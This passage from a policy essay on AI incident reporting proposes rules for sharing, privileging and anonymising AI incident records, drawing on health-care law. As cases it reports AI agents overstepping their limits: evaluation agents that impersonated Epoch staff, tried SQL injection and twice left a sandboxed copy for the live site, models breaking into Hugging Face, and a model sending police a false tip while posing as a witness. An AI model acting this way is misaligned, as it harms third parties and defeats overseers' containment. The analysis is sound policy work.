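The dispute over publication has a parallel inside the companies, where employees need to know what they may tell an evaluator. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. METR had been investigating the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation and had published a detailed report in late August.

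OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust, said the firings were "not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no further details.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes him as the technical point of contact for METR's investigation. They write that they followed the working norms of the time, and they deny being the source of a leak to the press. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. All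 three fear that former colleagues are afraid to raise concerns or work openly with outside organisations.

Public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employee authorised to speak to an evaluator can still send confidential material the evaluator didn't need. A company can also describe a disagreement about openness as a breach of confidentiality. The messages and the policy would show which happened here, but OpenAI has published neither the messages nor the details of the violation.

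An employee who can't tell which messages to an evaluator are allowed will probably send fewer of them, including ones the company would have approved. A written list of what staff may give an evaluator, and a named person who can approve anything else, would protect both the employee and the company's secrets.

### Two reports that no law required

Evaluators can cause incidents too. In October 2026, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) reports that the agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They looked for hidden parts of the site, impersonated Epoch staff by name and tried an SQL injection, an attack that sends commands to a database through an ordinary input. Trajectory redirected them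 to a local copy of the site, but they twice worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one.

Trajectory and Epoch each published a report on 13 November, though no regulator required them to. Trajectory described its own mistakes, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent from anyone whose systems they will test, monitor the test while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

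Neely thinks the organisations were this candid because each knew the other would publish. He compares such reports to the private safety records that insurers paid for before governments regulated ships and electrical goods. He concedes that two reports are limited evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect.

Mutual exposure probably encourages honesty, but it works only if the victim notices the incident and can identify who caused it. The Philadelphia police could not have known that their false tip came from an Anthropic model. When an agent fails inside its developer's systems, there may be no second party to publish the incident. A rule is needed most in those cases.

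### A draft rule

A rule against withholding AI incident records must first specify who is entitled to them, because these records have no equivalent of the patient and doctor who both want a health record shared.

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| 1. Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models, companies that deploy agents built on them, and commercial or contracted evaluators. Individuals and volunteer databases are exempt. |
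| 2. Who is entitled | Organisations and people the incident affected, for the parts that concern them; authorities, for the full record; members of the exchange, for the shared core; contracted evaluators, for what their contract covers. |
| 3. What is prohibited | Refusing, delaying or overcharging for a record; vetoing an evaluator's conclusions; punishing staff for communications that written policy allows; destroying logs after learning of an incident. |
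| 4. Knowledge | Developers: knew or should have known that the practice was likely to interfere. Deployers and evaluators: knew that it was unreasonable. |
| 5. Exceptions | Personal data, dangerous technical detail, unrepaired security flaws, trade secrets, a court order or criminal inquiry, an affected party's request for anonymity, and requests the holder cannot feasibly meet. |
| 6. Using an exception | Remove only the protected detail, give the reason in writing within ten working days, and set a date to review the decision. |
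| 7. Enforcement | One agency with power to demand logs, contracts and policies, and to fine companies from the day the rule takes effect. |

Part 6 matters most. Companies will have good reasons to withhold parts of many records, and they will be tempted to withhold a whole file for a reason that covers only one paragraph. Requiring a written reason for each deletion makes that harder and gives an investigator something to check, which ONC lacked in 2015.

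Deployers and evaluators get the more lenient knowledge standard because many are small and depend on a developer for their information. A very large deployer should arguably face the stricter standard, and a legislature could set the size above which it applies.

The fine has to be large enough to matter. Suppose that withholding a report saves a company $5 million in expected legal costs, and that investigators catch one such case in ten. To make withholding a bad bet, the fine has to exceed:

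$5 million / 0.1 = $50 million

The Cures Act's limit of $1 million per violation would be far too low to discourage withholding, unless the agency could count many violations. A limit based on annual revenue, as in the EU AI Act, would suit an industry that includes both start-ups and some of the world's largest companies.

The most worrying objection is that a duty to share records would lead companies to write fewer of them. Hospitals need patient records to treat people and send bills, so they could not respond to the Cures Act by keeping none. But an AI developer could avoid creating records by not investigating an odd transcript, or by discussing it over the phone. Part 3 stops a company from destroying logs once it knows about an incident, but a company that never looks for incidents won't know about them. The rule would need a separate duty to keep agents' logs for a minimum period,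 which fits GovAI's call for rules on preserving data.

### The rule applied to two cases

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI is a covered developer and Hugging Face is an affected organisation, so Hugging Face could demand a record of what the agents did on its servers and which stolen credentials they used. OpenAI could keep an unrepaired flaw out of the public version for a limited time, but not out of Hugging Face's copy, because Hugging Face needs that information to repair its systems. Hugging Face could demand the record even though California did not consider the incident reportable, because the right to the record doesn't depend on a reporting threshold.

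METR could publish its conclusions after OpenAI had checked the draft for protected details. METR could also list what it had requested but not received. To judge the dismissals, the agency could read the researchers' messages and OpenAI's policy. Firing the researchers for those messages would break the rule if the policy allowed what they sent, but not if they sent confidential material that the policy clearly excluded. If the policy was too vague to tell, the agency should at least order OpenAI to rewrite it, and there is a fair argument for giving the researchers the benefit of the doubt.

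In the case of the visa applications, the anonymity exception would let Anthropic leave out the names of organisations that asked not to be identified. Anthropic would still have to share the dates, the cause and the model version with other members of the exchange, or claim a different exception for each. It could refuse a rival's request for the full transcripts, since members are entitled only to the shared core. The State Department could ask for the parts of the transcripts that show what the model submitted.

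The rule would have done little to shorten the delay between the first application in May and Anthropic's discovery of it, because no one had yet made a record to withhold. A duty to search for incidents would address that delay, but it would be much heavier than a duty to share what a search finds. A small deployer could not do anything like Anthropic's expanded search for cybersecurity incidents.

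## Protect candid reports without hiding wrongdoing

A rule against withholding can force a company to hand over a report but not to write a candid one. The most useful sentence for another laboratory might be "we knew in June that the agent could reach live websites, and nobody fixed it". A plaintiff's lawyer would want to read that sentence to a jury, and a prosecutor might want it too.

American companies can already protect candid reports by having their lawyers run the investigation. The findings are then often privileged, meaning a court can't order the company to produce them. But showing them to a rival can forfeit the privilege, so the findings tend to stay in the legal department. Some companies write less down. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites research on that habit, and a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely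 to report incidents if litigants could not obtain the reports.

### What the Patient Safety Act protects

Congress faced this problem in medicine and passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under the Act, a hospital can join a patient safety organisation (PSO), a government-listed private body that collects reports of medical errors, looks for causes and advises its members. Health insurers can't run a PSO.

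When a hospital writes an analysis for its patient safety organization (PSO) and sends it, the document becomes "patient safety work product". Courts generally can't order the hospital to produce it, and nobody can get it through a freedom-of-information request. This protection doesn't cover medical records, bills or anything else the hospital keeps separately, so a hospital can't make an existing document secret by sending the PSO a copy.

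The Act also called for a national database of errors. The health department's research agency, AHRQ, wrote the Common Formats, a set of standard definitions and forms, so that reports from different hospitals could be combined. A contractor removes identifying details before the reports reach the database.

### Hospitals joined, but the data stayed put

The health department's (HHS) Office of Inspector General reviewed the programme 14 years after the Act, in *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019). It surveyed a random sample of 600 hospitals and all 82 PSOs, and 474 hospitals and 74 PSOs responded.

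It found that 59% of hospitals worked with a PSO. Of these, 83% called the legal protections a very important reason for joining, and 80% said the PSO's feedback had helped prevent further harm. For example, one PSO warned its members about a faulty medical device, and a hospital then found and fixed the fault. These are the hospitals' own opinions, but they are good evidence that the privilege attracted members.

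The national database did much worse. It accepted only reports in the Common Formats, and 31 of the 74 PSOs neither collected reports in those formats nor converted them. Only 18 PSOs had ever sent data, and three of them had supplied 87% of the 1.8 million records.

The forms were part of the problem. Forty PSOs said the Common Formats captured too little information, and 31 said they captured too much. One PSO said as many as 80% of its events ended up under "other". More than half of the PSOs also couldn't see what they or their members would gain from sending data. The database's public website was also late, opening only in June 2019, partly because the process for removing identities had limited the data's usefulness.

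The inspector general's follow-up, *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), shows no improvement. In 2022, only three of 44 PSOs that worked with hospitals sent anything to the database. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one PSO alone said it collected 500,000 a year. Some hospitals feared that the health department would punish them for what they reported, even though its agencies can't see identifiable reports.

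So the privilege led many hospitals to confide in an organisation they had chosen, but it did not lead that organisation to pass the information on. An AI exchange that copied only the privilege would probably get the same result. The first recipient would also need a reason to forward the record, such as a requirement to do so in the conditions of its government listing.

### One fall, two documents

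In May 2022 a patient named Marietta Jones fell in a Kentucky hospital and broke her hip. Her illness had left her confused, so she couldn't remember the fall, and her medical record didn't describe it. When she sued, the hospital refused to hand over an eight-page incident report, written the day she fell, and a 40-page root cause analysis. The trial judge ordered it to produce the report and the factual parts of the analysis.

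In *Marietta Gelanie Jones v. William Anthony Kitchen* (2025), the Kentucky Supreme Court let Jones have the hospital's incident report but none of its analysis. State regulations require hospitals to track incidents, so the hospital would have had to write the report anyway. It had prepared the analysis for its patient safety organization, and the court found nothing in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act that lets a litigant extract the facts from such a document. Jones could still get those facts from other documents, written questions and sworn testimony.

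Other courts have set different limits on the privilege. In the Eleventh Circuit's *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), a surgeon dismissed after making errors wanted files on colleagues who had also made errors but kept their jobs. The trial court held that files with more than one purpose are not privileged. The appeals court found no such rule in the Act and told the trial court to reconsider. It also noted the health department's advice that a hospital can keep separate systems for privileged work and for records that other laws require.

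A Pennsylvania court, by contrast, refused to protect either the event report or the root cause analysis, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. It did so even though the hospital's director said the hospital had sent the analysis to its PSO. These disagreements between courts help explain the hospitals' mistrust, because the person writing an analysis doesn't know which court will later decide whether to order its disclosure. In the 2019 survey, 57% of hospitals that worked with a PSO had trouble determining what the privilege covered.

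An AI law should therefore specify which document is protected and what must stay out of it. The Kentucky approach is the easiest to follow. Under it, litigants can obtain a record that the law requires but not a voluntary analysis of that record.

### Who gets the report, and whether it has a name on it

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that reporting systems are usually designed either to help people learn from failures or to hold somebody responsible. Few do both, because people don't volunteer their mistakes to an office that can fine them.

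Mandatory reporting usually covers severe harm and can work well. Wei and Heim cite a study of American data-breach laws in which compulsory reporting to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by about 10%. But exemptions can leave gaps. Where a law exempted encrypted data, companies didn't report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Voluntary reporting is better suited to near misses, since no harm has occurred and there is little to punish.

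*Anonymous or named.* Employees who fear reprisals may report only anonymously, but then nobody can ask them follow-up questions. In a confidential system, the recipient knows who reported and removes the name before sharing the report. Companies that report under a legal duty are usually named, at least to the authority.

Reports can go to a regulator or to a neutral recipient. The space agency NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA can't penalise airlines and, with some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s.

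Neutrality alone is not enough, however. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that participation could be similarly low in AI, because developers compete hard and share little about their models. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes rely on labour unions, which AI developers' staff mostly lack.

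This comparison supports separate recipients for the mandatory and voluntary channels proposed earlier. A regulator should receive reports of serious incidents, and a body with no power to fine should receive the voluntary analyses. If one office received both, companies would write the analyses as guardedly as the mandatory reports.

### What protects an AI developer now

AI developers have no equivalent of the Patient Safety Act. They have a few narrower protections, each of which stops only some of the people who might use a report against them.

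| Protection | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Keeps incident reports out of public-records requests | A plaintiff can seek the company's own copy in court |
| White House advice, November 2026 | Asks federal agencies to limit penalties for 12 months | States, courts and private plaintiffs can ignore it |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Limits liability for sharing data on cyber threats | Failures with no security threat; due to expire on 11 December 2026 |

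On 12 November, White House task force officials reversed the tone of the White House's October demand. They told agencies that their usual approach to cyber incidents might discourage companies from sharing important information, and recommended limiting regulatory liability for the next year and possibly longer, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026).

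A company would be unwise to rely on this yet. The account comes from an unnamed official, and the meeting was private. The advice is not law, and it is unclear whether the Federal Trade Commission will follow it. Only weeks earlier, the commission had raised the threat of legal action over AI product safety. A lawsuit can also easily outlast a 12-month promise. At the same meeting, the task force discussed letting banks, energy firms and emergency services report attacks without fear of legal consequences (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

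The 2015 Act offers much firmer protection while it remains in force. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government and each other. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists its main benefits: limits on liability for sharing, an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, and a guarantee that sharing doesn't waive legal privilege. The privilege guarantee removes the main drawback of running an investigation through lawyers.

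The Act would cover only some AI incidents. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the methods they used and the flaws they exploited would probably have qualified as threat indicators. The visa applications that Anthropic's model filed through a public form probably would not have qualified, and a chatbot that encourages self-harm clearly falls outside the Act.

Congress let the Act lapse in September 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, wants any long renewal to include a provision on free speech, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains.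 The dispute has nothing to do with AI incidents, but it could remove the best legal protection for sharing some of them, so an exchange shouldn't depend on the Act.

### Sharing with competitors

The 2015 Act also protects companies from antitrust claims, and its lapse in 2025 removed that protection along with the limits on liability (Friedman, 2025, *Senate continuing resolution includes CISA 2015 reauthorization, reversing reductions in force*). Such claims are a current concern for AI developers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government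 for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

Both men may be right, because "safety talks" can mean either sharing information or agreeing to hold back releases. American antitrust law does not forbid competitors to exchange information, but courts usually ask whether an exchange harms competition and whether its benefits outweigh the harm. Telling a rival how an agent escaped from a test environment is unlikely to raise prices. An agreement that no lab will release a model until every lab has fixed the problem is much riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy. A waiver would matter far more for that agreement than for sharing a report of the escape.

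This distinction has some official support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, largely because the information is technical and doesn't concern prices. This reasoning fits most incident records but fits evaluation records less well, because an unreleased model's scores can reveal to rivals what a lab plans to sell and when.

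Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some safety information under their own agreement. Any wider exchange should keep prices, customers, costs and release dates out of its records, and each company should decide separately how to respond to a warning. A neutral body could hold test results on unreleased models until release and report only urgent dangers before then. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better choice for incident records, since a broad exemption could also protect a real cartel.

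### What victims stand to lose

People harmed by an AI system may need the documents that a privilege would hide. Experts at a patient safety group told the HHS Office of Inspector General for its 2025 report that some hospitals may be misusing the Patient Safety Act by reporting an event to a patient safety organization (PSO) just to keep it from the patient's family. The inspector general did not establish whether this happens. But patients have little part in the programme, and most of the five PSOs the office interviewed did not accept reports from them.

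Victims of AI systems could be in a worse position than Jones was. A hospital employee was with her when she fell, and her lawyer could question that person under oath. When an agent harms somebody, there may be no human witness, and the only record may be a log on the developer's servers. A privilege covering that log could end the victim's case.

The new privilege should protect a company's analysis but not the facts. Prompts, logs, model versions, test results and earlier warnings should stay outside it, just as medical records do. Victims would lose less than it first appears, because companies can already withhold an internal analysis from them by having lawyers commission it. The privilege would mainly let companies share that analysis with other developers.

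Under Kentucky's rule, a company can still state an important fact only in its privileged analysis. The victim then has to discover it through months of expensive questioning, and may never think to ask about it. An AI law should require every fact in the analysis to also appear in the open report. A judge could compare the two in private and release any facts the company left out of the report.

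### Splitting the Philadelphia report

The table below splits the record of the false homicide tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police into open and privileged parts. This case is a convenient example because much of the factual record is already public. The open column describes what the company would have to disclose, and the privileged column gives hypothetical examples of what a candid review might contain.

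| Subject | Open report | Privileged analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The text of the tip, sent at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July | Theories about why the model posed as a witness |
| Instructions | The task and its limits, word for word | Which missing instruction mattered most |
| Detection | Anthropic found the tip on 28 September | Why earlier checks missed it, and whose job they were |
| Earlier warnings | Each warning, with its date and recipient | Whether a careful team would have acted on it |
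| Repairs | Each change and its date | Repairs the team rejected, and why |
| Evidence | The full transcript and who holds it | Drafts and notes written for the review |

The police, the regulator and any plaintiff could obtain the open report. The neutral body would receive both documents and could pass the lessons to other developers. Almost everything in the 15-field incident record proposed earlier belongs in the open report. Only field 14, on causes and safeguards, needs to be split between the two, with known causes in the open report and speculation in the analysis.

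A company would be most tempted to cheat on the row for earlier warnings. Suppose an engineer had emailed a manager in June to say that test agents could submit forms on live websites. The email existed before the review, so the open report has to list it, even if the reviewers discuss it at length. Their opinion that ignoring the email was the main cause of the incident would be privileged. A plaintiff could show the jury the email and argue the same thing, but couldn't quote the company's reviewers agreeing. That is a real loss for the plaintiff, accepted so that the company will write the opinion down and share it.

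Companies may be more afraid of listing repairs in the open report than they need to be. In American federal courts, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an incident to prove that the company was negligent, although the court may admit it as evidence for other purposes.

### Terms for a safe harbour

A privilege controls evidence, but a company may also fear a fine. GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbours addresses that second fear, and it complements the penalties for withholding. The relief has to be large enough to change the company's decision. Suppose an incident would bring a $20 million fine, and the company thinks regulators have a 30% chance of discovering it unaided. The expected cost of staying silent is:

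0.3 × $20 million = $6 million

Reporting makes discovery certain, so it pays only if the safe harbour cuts the fine below $6 million, a reduction of more than 70%. If regulators had an 80% chance of finding the incident themselves, a reduction of just over 20% would do. Better detection therefore lets a government offer less forgiveness. (A penalty for silence would have the same effect.)

Aviation has used such a bargain for decades. A pilot who reports to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation, though the FAA can still record the violation. The offer excludes crimes, accidents, and pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

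An AI version could use similar terms:

- The company tells the authority and everyone affected within ten days of discovering the incident, or sooner if the law requires it.
- It keeps the logs and corrects its report as it learns more.
- It gets relief from regulators' fines, while victims keep their right to sue.
- It gets no relief for deliberate or criminal conduct, false statements, a death or serious injury, or a repeat of a failure it had promised to fix.

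Excluding deaths and serious injuries will discourage some candour about the worst events. That seems acceptable, because reporting those events should be compulsory and the privilege would still cover the analysis. Under these terms, OpenAI would have lost its relief over the Medicare portal by waiting a month to tell the Australian government. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police nine or ten days after finding the false tip, so it would barely have met the deadline.

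## Share records without exposing people, secrets or dangerous detail

A company that no longer fears a lawsuit may still have good reasons to leave information out of a record. One incident log can contain a user's account of a mental breakdown, an engineer's name and a password that still works. American hospitals have shared equally private material for more than 20 years under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which permits far more sharing than many people believe.

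### What HIPAA permits

HIPAA lets a hospital send a patient's record to another doctor for treatment, to an insurer for payment, or to a partner for work such as quality improvement, without the patient's written permission. ONC's *The Real HIPAA Supports Interoperability* calls the common belief that HIPAA makes exchange difficult or impossible "a misconception". But HIPAA permits these disclosures without requiring them, so a hospital's own policy can still block them. Some states also have stricter laws.

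For most purposes other than treatment, a US hospital must share only the "minimum necessary" information. The federal health department's *Minimum Necessary Requirement* explains that hospitals can write a standard protocol for routine requests instead of reviewing each one. An AI exchange could similarly set a fixed list of fields for each kind of recipient. Treatment is exempt, presumably because a doctor can't know in advance which details will matter. Someone investigating an agent's failure has a similar problem, since the cause may be anywhere in the log, but a rival lab that wants to avoid the same failure needs much less information.

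HIPAA stops applying once a hospital has de-identified the data, which it can do in two ways. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, internet addresses, most places smaller than a state and every part of a date except the year. It must also not know of any way to identify someone from what remains. Alternatively, an expert can determine that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the reasons. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) concedes that some risk remains either way. (The law calls the list of 18 a "Safe Harbor", which has nothing to do with safe harbours for companies that report incidents.)

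Following the list would reduce each date in an incident record to a year, so nobody could tell whether a company had met a 15-day deadline. An expert could instead let the dates stay, or replace them with intervals such as "found after three days".

Addiction treatment records have stricter protection than other medical records, because fear of prosecution can keep people from seeking help. Under rules that became compulsory in February 2026, a patient can sign one consent for all future uses of their records for treatment, payment and health care operations. But HHS explains that nobody can use the records in legal proceedings against the patient without specific consent or a court order. Chatbot users confide similar things, so an AI exchange should put the same limit on anyone who receives their conversations.

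### Did privacy laws reduce exchange?

Miller and Tucker's *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2008) covers 2,910 hospitals, some in states that restricted hospitals' disclosure of patient information. It estimates that such laws reduced adoption of electronic records by 24%. *State Privacy Rules Reduce Electronic Medical Sharing by 24%* (2009), an announcement by INFORMS, which published the final paper, gives the same total, or 11% per three-year period. The announcement's title refers to sharing, but the study measured adoption.

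The likely mechanism is that an electronic records system is more useful to a hospital when nearby hospitals can exchange records with it. One hospital's adoption made a neighbouring hospital's adoption about 7% more likely in states without a hospital privacy law, but had almost no effect in states with one.

States with privacy laws also differed from other states in size and income. To isolate the effect of the laws, Miller and Tucker used two measures of how much residents cared about privacy: sign-ups to the "Do Not Call" list and opposition to national identity cards. This method could mislead, because people who dislike identity cards may also distrust electronic records. But the laws had no significant effect on hospitals' adoption of software that doesn't depend on sharing data for its benefits, so a general dislike of technology probably doesn't explain the result.

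A later study, *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016), found more encouraging results among states that offered incentives, usually funding, to regional health information exchanges. Only the states that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in working exchanges. *Researchers Find Privacy Regulation Can Improve, Rather Than Impair, Technology Adoption* (Simmons, 2016) puts that increase at 11% for 2004 to 2009. Privacy laws without incentives could reduce the number of exchanges. The states that did both may simply have been better organised, but the results are still a reason to fund an AI exchange and settle its privacy rules at the same time.

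### Why removing names is not enough

Washington State used to sell a file of nearly all its hospital stays for $50, without names or street addresses. The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney compared the file with 81 news stories about named people in hospital, and 35 of the stories matched exactly one record. Some of those records revealed drug use or sexually transmitted diseases that the news stories had not mentioned. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues repeated this comparison with two other states' files.

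| State | People named in the news | Matched one record | Would still match after removing HIPAA's 18 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 244 | 69 (28%) | 8 (3%) |
| Vermont | 47 | 16 (34%) | 5 (11%) |

Following HIPAA's list would have prevented most, but not all, of the matches. People whose accidents make the news are easier to find than most patients, so these rates don't apply to everyone in the files. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, a health department official responded to such studies by saying that the standard was never meant to eliminate the risk.

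Reports of AI incidents are especially vulnerable to this method because public databases collect incidents from the press. An exchange should link an anonymised report to news articles about the same incident to avoid counting it twice, but the link may identify the victim to anyone who follows it. The exchange should restrict access to the link whenever the article names somebody the report does not.

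Free text is harder to protect than a table of codes. HHS gives the example of a patient described in the notes as executive vice president of the state university. Removing the name would do little to hide the patient's identity, because the job title could still reveal it.

AI has also made it cheap to identify people from redacted records. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an AI agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some details. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists and named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. They had to check the matches by hand, so the exact figure is uncertain, and scientists who discuss their own published research are easier to find than most chatbot users. But the agent cost only $1 to $4 per profile, so somebody could try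 it on thousands of users.

NIST (2016) warned that data that seems anonymous today may become identifiable when somebody releases another dataset. Nobody can take back a published transcript when that happens, which is a good reason to keep whole conversations out of public records.

### What is sensitive in an AI record

| Material | What could go wrong | When the danger ends |
|---|---|---|
| User conversations | Someone identifies the user, or uses the words against them | Rarely within the user's lifetime |
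| Staff names | Harassment, or blame for an honest report | Rarely |
| Trade secrets | A rival copies a method or learns about an unreleased model | Often when the product comes out |
| Security details | An attacker exploits the flaw | When everyone affected has repaired it |
| Chemical or biological detail | Someone gets help with a weapon | Possibly never |
| Test questions | They enter training data and inflate later scores | When evaluators retire the test |

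The draft rule on withholding would require a written reason for each deletion, because privacy can be a pretext. The reason is credible if it names the field, the person or thing at risk, and the harm or law involved. User privacy is a good reason to remove a conversation, but not to remove the model's version or the time of detection.

Dangerous content needs a stricter default. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides results into three tiers: public, shared with trusted expert networks, and private. Information moves to a wider group only when there is high confidence that it should. The Forum worries about instructions that could help an attacker, and also about "attention hazards", where merely pointing something out does damage. For example, an attacker who read that one model is unusually good at a difficult laboratory step would know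 which model to try.

Test questions are harmless to read but lose their value if a model trains on them. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a 200-question test, and 50 of the questions leak into its training data. If it now gets all 50 right, its expected score is:

(50 + 0.6 × 150) / 200 = 70%

A model trained on leaked test tasks can appear to have improved by 10 points without becoming any more capable. Incident records can leak these tasks because many of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, and their transcripts contain the tasks. Evaluators often put a unique string of characters in test files so that developers can filter them out of training data. An exchange should put one in its transcripts too, although the string works only if developers filter for it.

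### Logs that cross borders

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, whereas HIPAA, the US health privacy law, mainly covers health providers, insurers and their contractors. A log that replaces users' names with codes is still covered by the GDPR if the company keeps the key linking codes to names, because only truly anonymous data is exempt.

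Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to share personal data. A legal duty qualifies only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so Article 55 of the AI Act could support a report to the AI Office, but California's SB 53 could not support one to the state government. A voluntary exchange would probably rely on the company's "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the user's interests. Chat logs contain a lot of information about health, sexuality and political opinions, and sharing it requires a further justification.

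In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This helps an exchange that sends coded records without the key, but less so if the records include free text, because a $4 search is a fairly reasonable means of identifying people from that text. The sender must still tell users which recipients may get their data.

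Sending personal data outside Europe requires another step. A company can send it to a country the Commission has approved, or to an American company that has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Otherwise it usually signs the Commission's standard contract and checks whether the recipient's national law would undermine that contract. The Framework doesn't cover US government agencies, and a foreign agency's demand does not by itself make a transfer lawful. The Court of Justice struck down both of the Framework's predecessors, so an exchange shouldn't depend on the Framework alone.

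For most incidents, the simplest solution is to keep the log in Europe and send only a structured record without personal data.

### The tools and what readers lose

Redaction is the simplest tool, but readers can't check whether the missing words would change their understanding of what happened. If a company deletes half of an agent's instructions, outsiders can't tell whether the agent disobeyed them. Consistent substitutes such as "patient A" and "patient B" at least let readers follow who did what. A plain hash does little to hide a phone number, because a computer that hashes a billion numbers a second can try all ten billion ten-digit numbers in ten seconds and find the match. HHS therefore treats a code made by hashing without a secret key as an identifier.

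Summaries by category, such as "14 cases of unauthorised access in March", reveal much less about individuals. But the reader has to trust whoever did the sorting, and can't check whether a case filed under "minor" was minor. Small categories can still identify people, so the publisher may have to merge those categories, which hides rare events.

Records can be shared in tiers, with different versions for different recipients. After Sweeney's study, Washington State offered summaries to everyone, a redacted file to buyers who signed an agreement, and the full fields only to applicants who passed a review. For AI, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending details of training runs only to governments. Incidents, near misses and evaluation results would also go to independent experts, and to other developers if those developers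 also contribute information. That condition discourages free riders, but an exchange should waive it for small companies with little to contribute.

Under tiered sharing, the public can't check that the regulator received a fuller account than the public version. A partial remedy is to publish a hash of the full record, with random text added to the record before hashing so that nobody can use the hash to guess the contents. A court that later obtains the record and the random text can confirm that nobody has altered the record since the hash was published.

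A recipient also needs to know whether it may pass a record on. Security teams use the labels in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, which comes from an international association of incident-response teams:

- RED is for the individual recipients only.
- AMBER is for people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know. AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients.
- GREEN is for the wider community, but not for public channels.
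- CLEAR is for anyone.

Under FIRST's Traffic Light Protocol, a recipient needs the source's permission to share a report more widely than its label allows. The labels are easy to learn but leave gaps that an AI exchange would have to fill. AMBER allows sharing with an organisation's "clients", by which FIRST means those who receive cybersecurity services from it. An AI company could read this as all its customers, so AMBER+STRICT, which limits sharing to the organisation itself, is safer. The exchange would also have to define the "community" that can see GREEN reports, and say whether staff can paste a RED report, which is for individual recipients only, into a chatbot. The labels do not override freedom-of-information laws. Someone who relies on a GREEN report in public can't publish it, so sceptics can't check the claim.

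Traffic Light labels control who sees a record but not what they do with it. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement adds a list of nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards and planning incident response. The Forum reports that the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, though outsiders can't see the shared material to verify this. A limit on use is hard to enforce, because an engineer can't forget a rival's method after reading about it. An exchange should prohibit training on its records, except for safety work that the source has approved.

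Yoo and colleagues point out that agreements that ban re-identifying patients discourage honest researchers from exposing weaknesses in the anonymisation, but may not stop a company that profits from linking the data. An exchange for AI records should therefore let recipients test its anonymisation and report the results privately.

Outsiders can analyse the full data in a secure room, on computers that the holder or a neutral body controls, and take away only results that staff have checked. This suits dangerous evaluations and long transcripts. Readers of the published analysis can't repeat it, so letting in a second team would help. Even the analysts may not know what the holder left out, and a right to inspect the original logs would help with that. Remote access from another country can count as a transfer under the GDPR, so European logs may need analysts in Europe.

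Another option is to let researchers analyze records without seeing them. With England's OpenSAFELY system, researchers write a program using dummy data, the system runs it on real patient records, and the researchers see only the checked results. AI companies could answer questions about their logs in the same way. However, researchers couldn't notice something odd by reading the logs, or confirm that the program ran on all of them.

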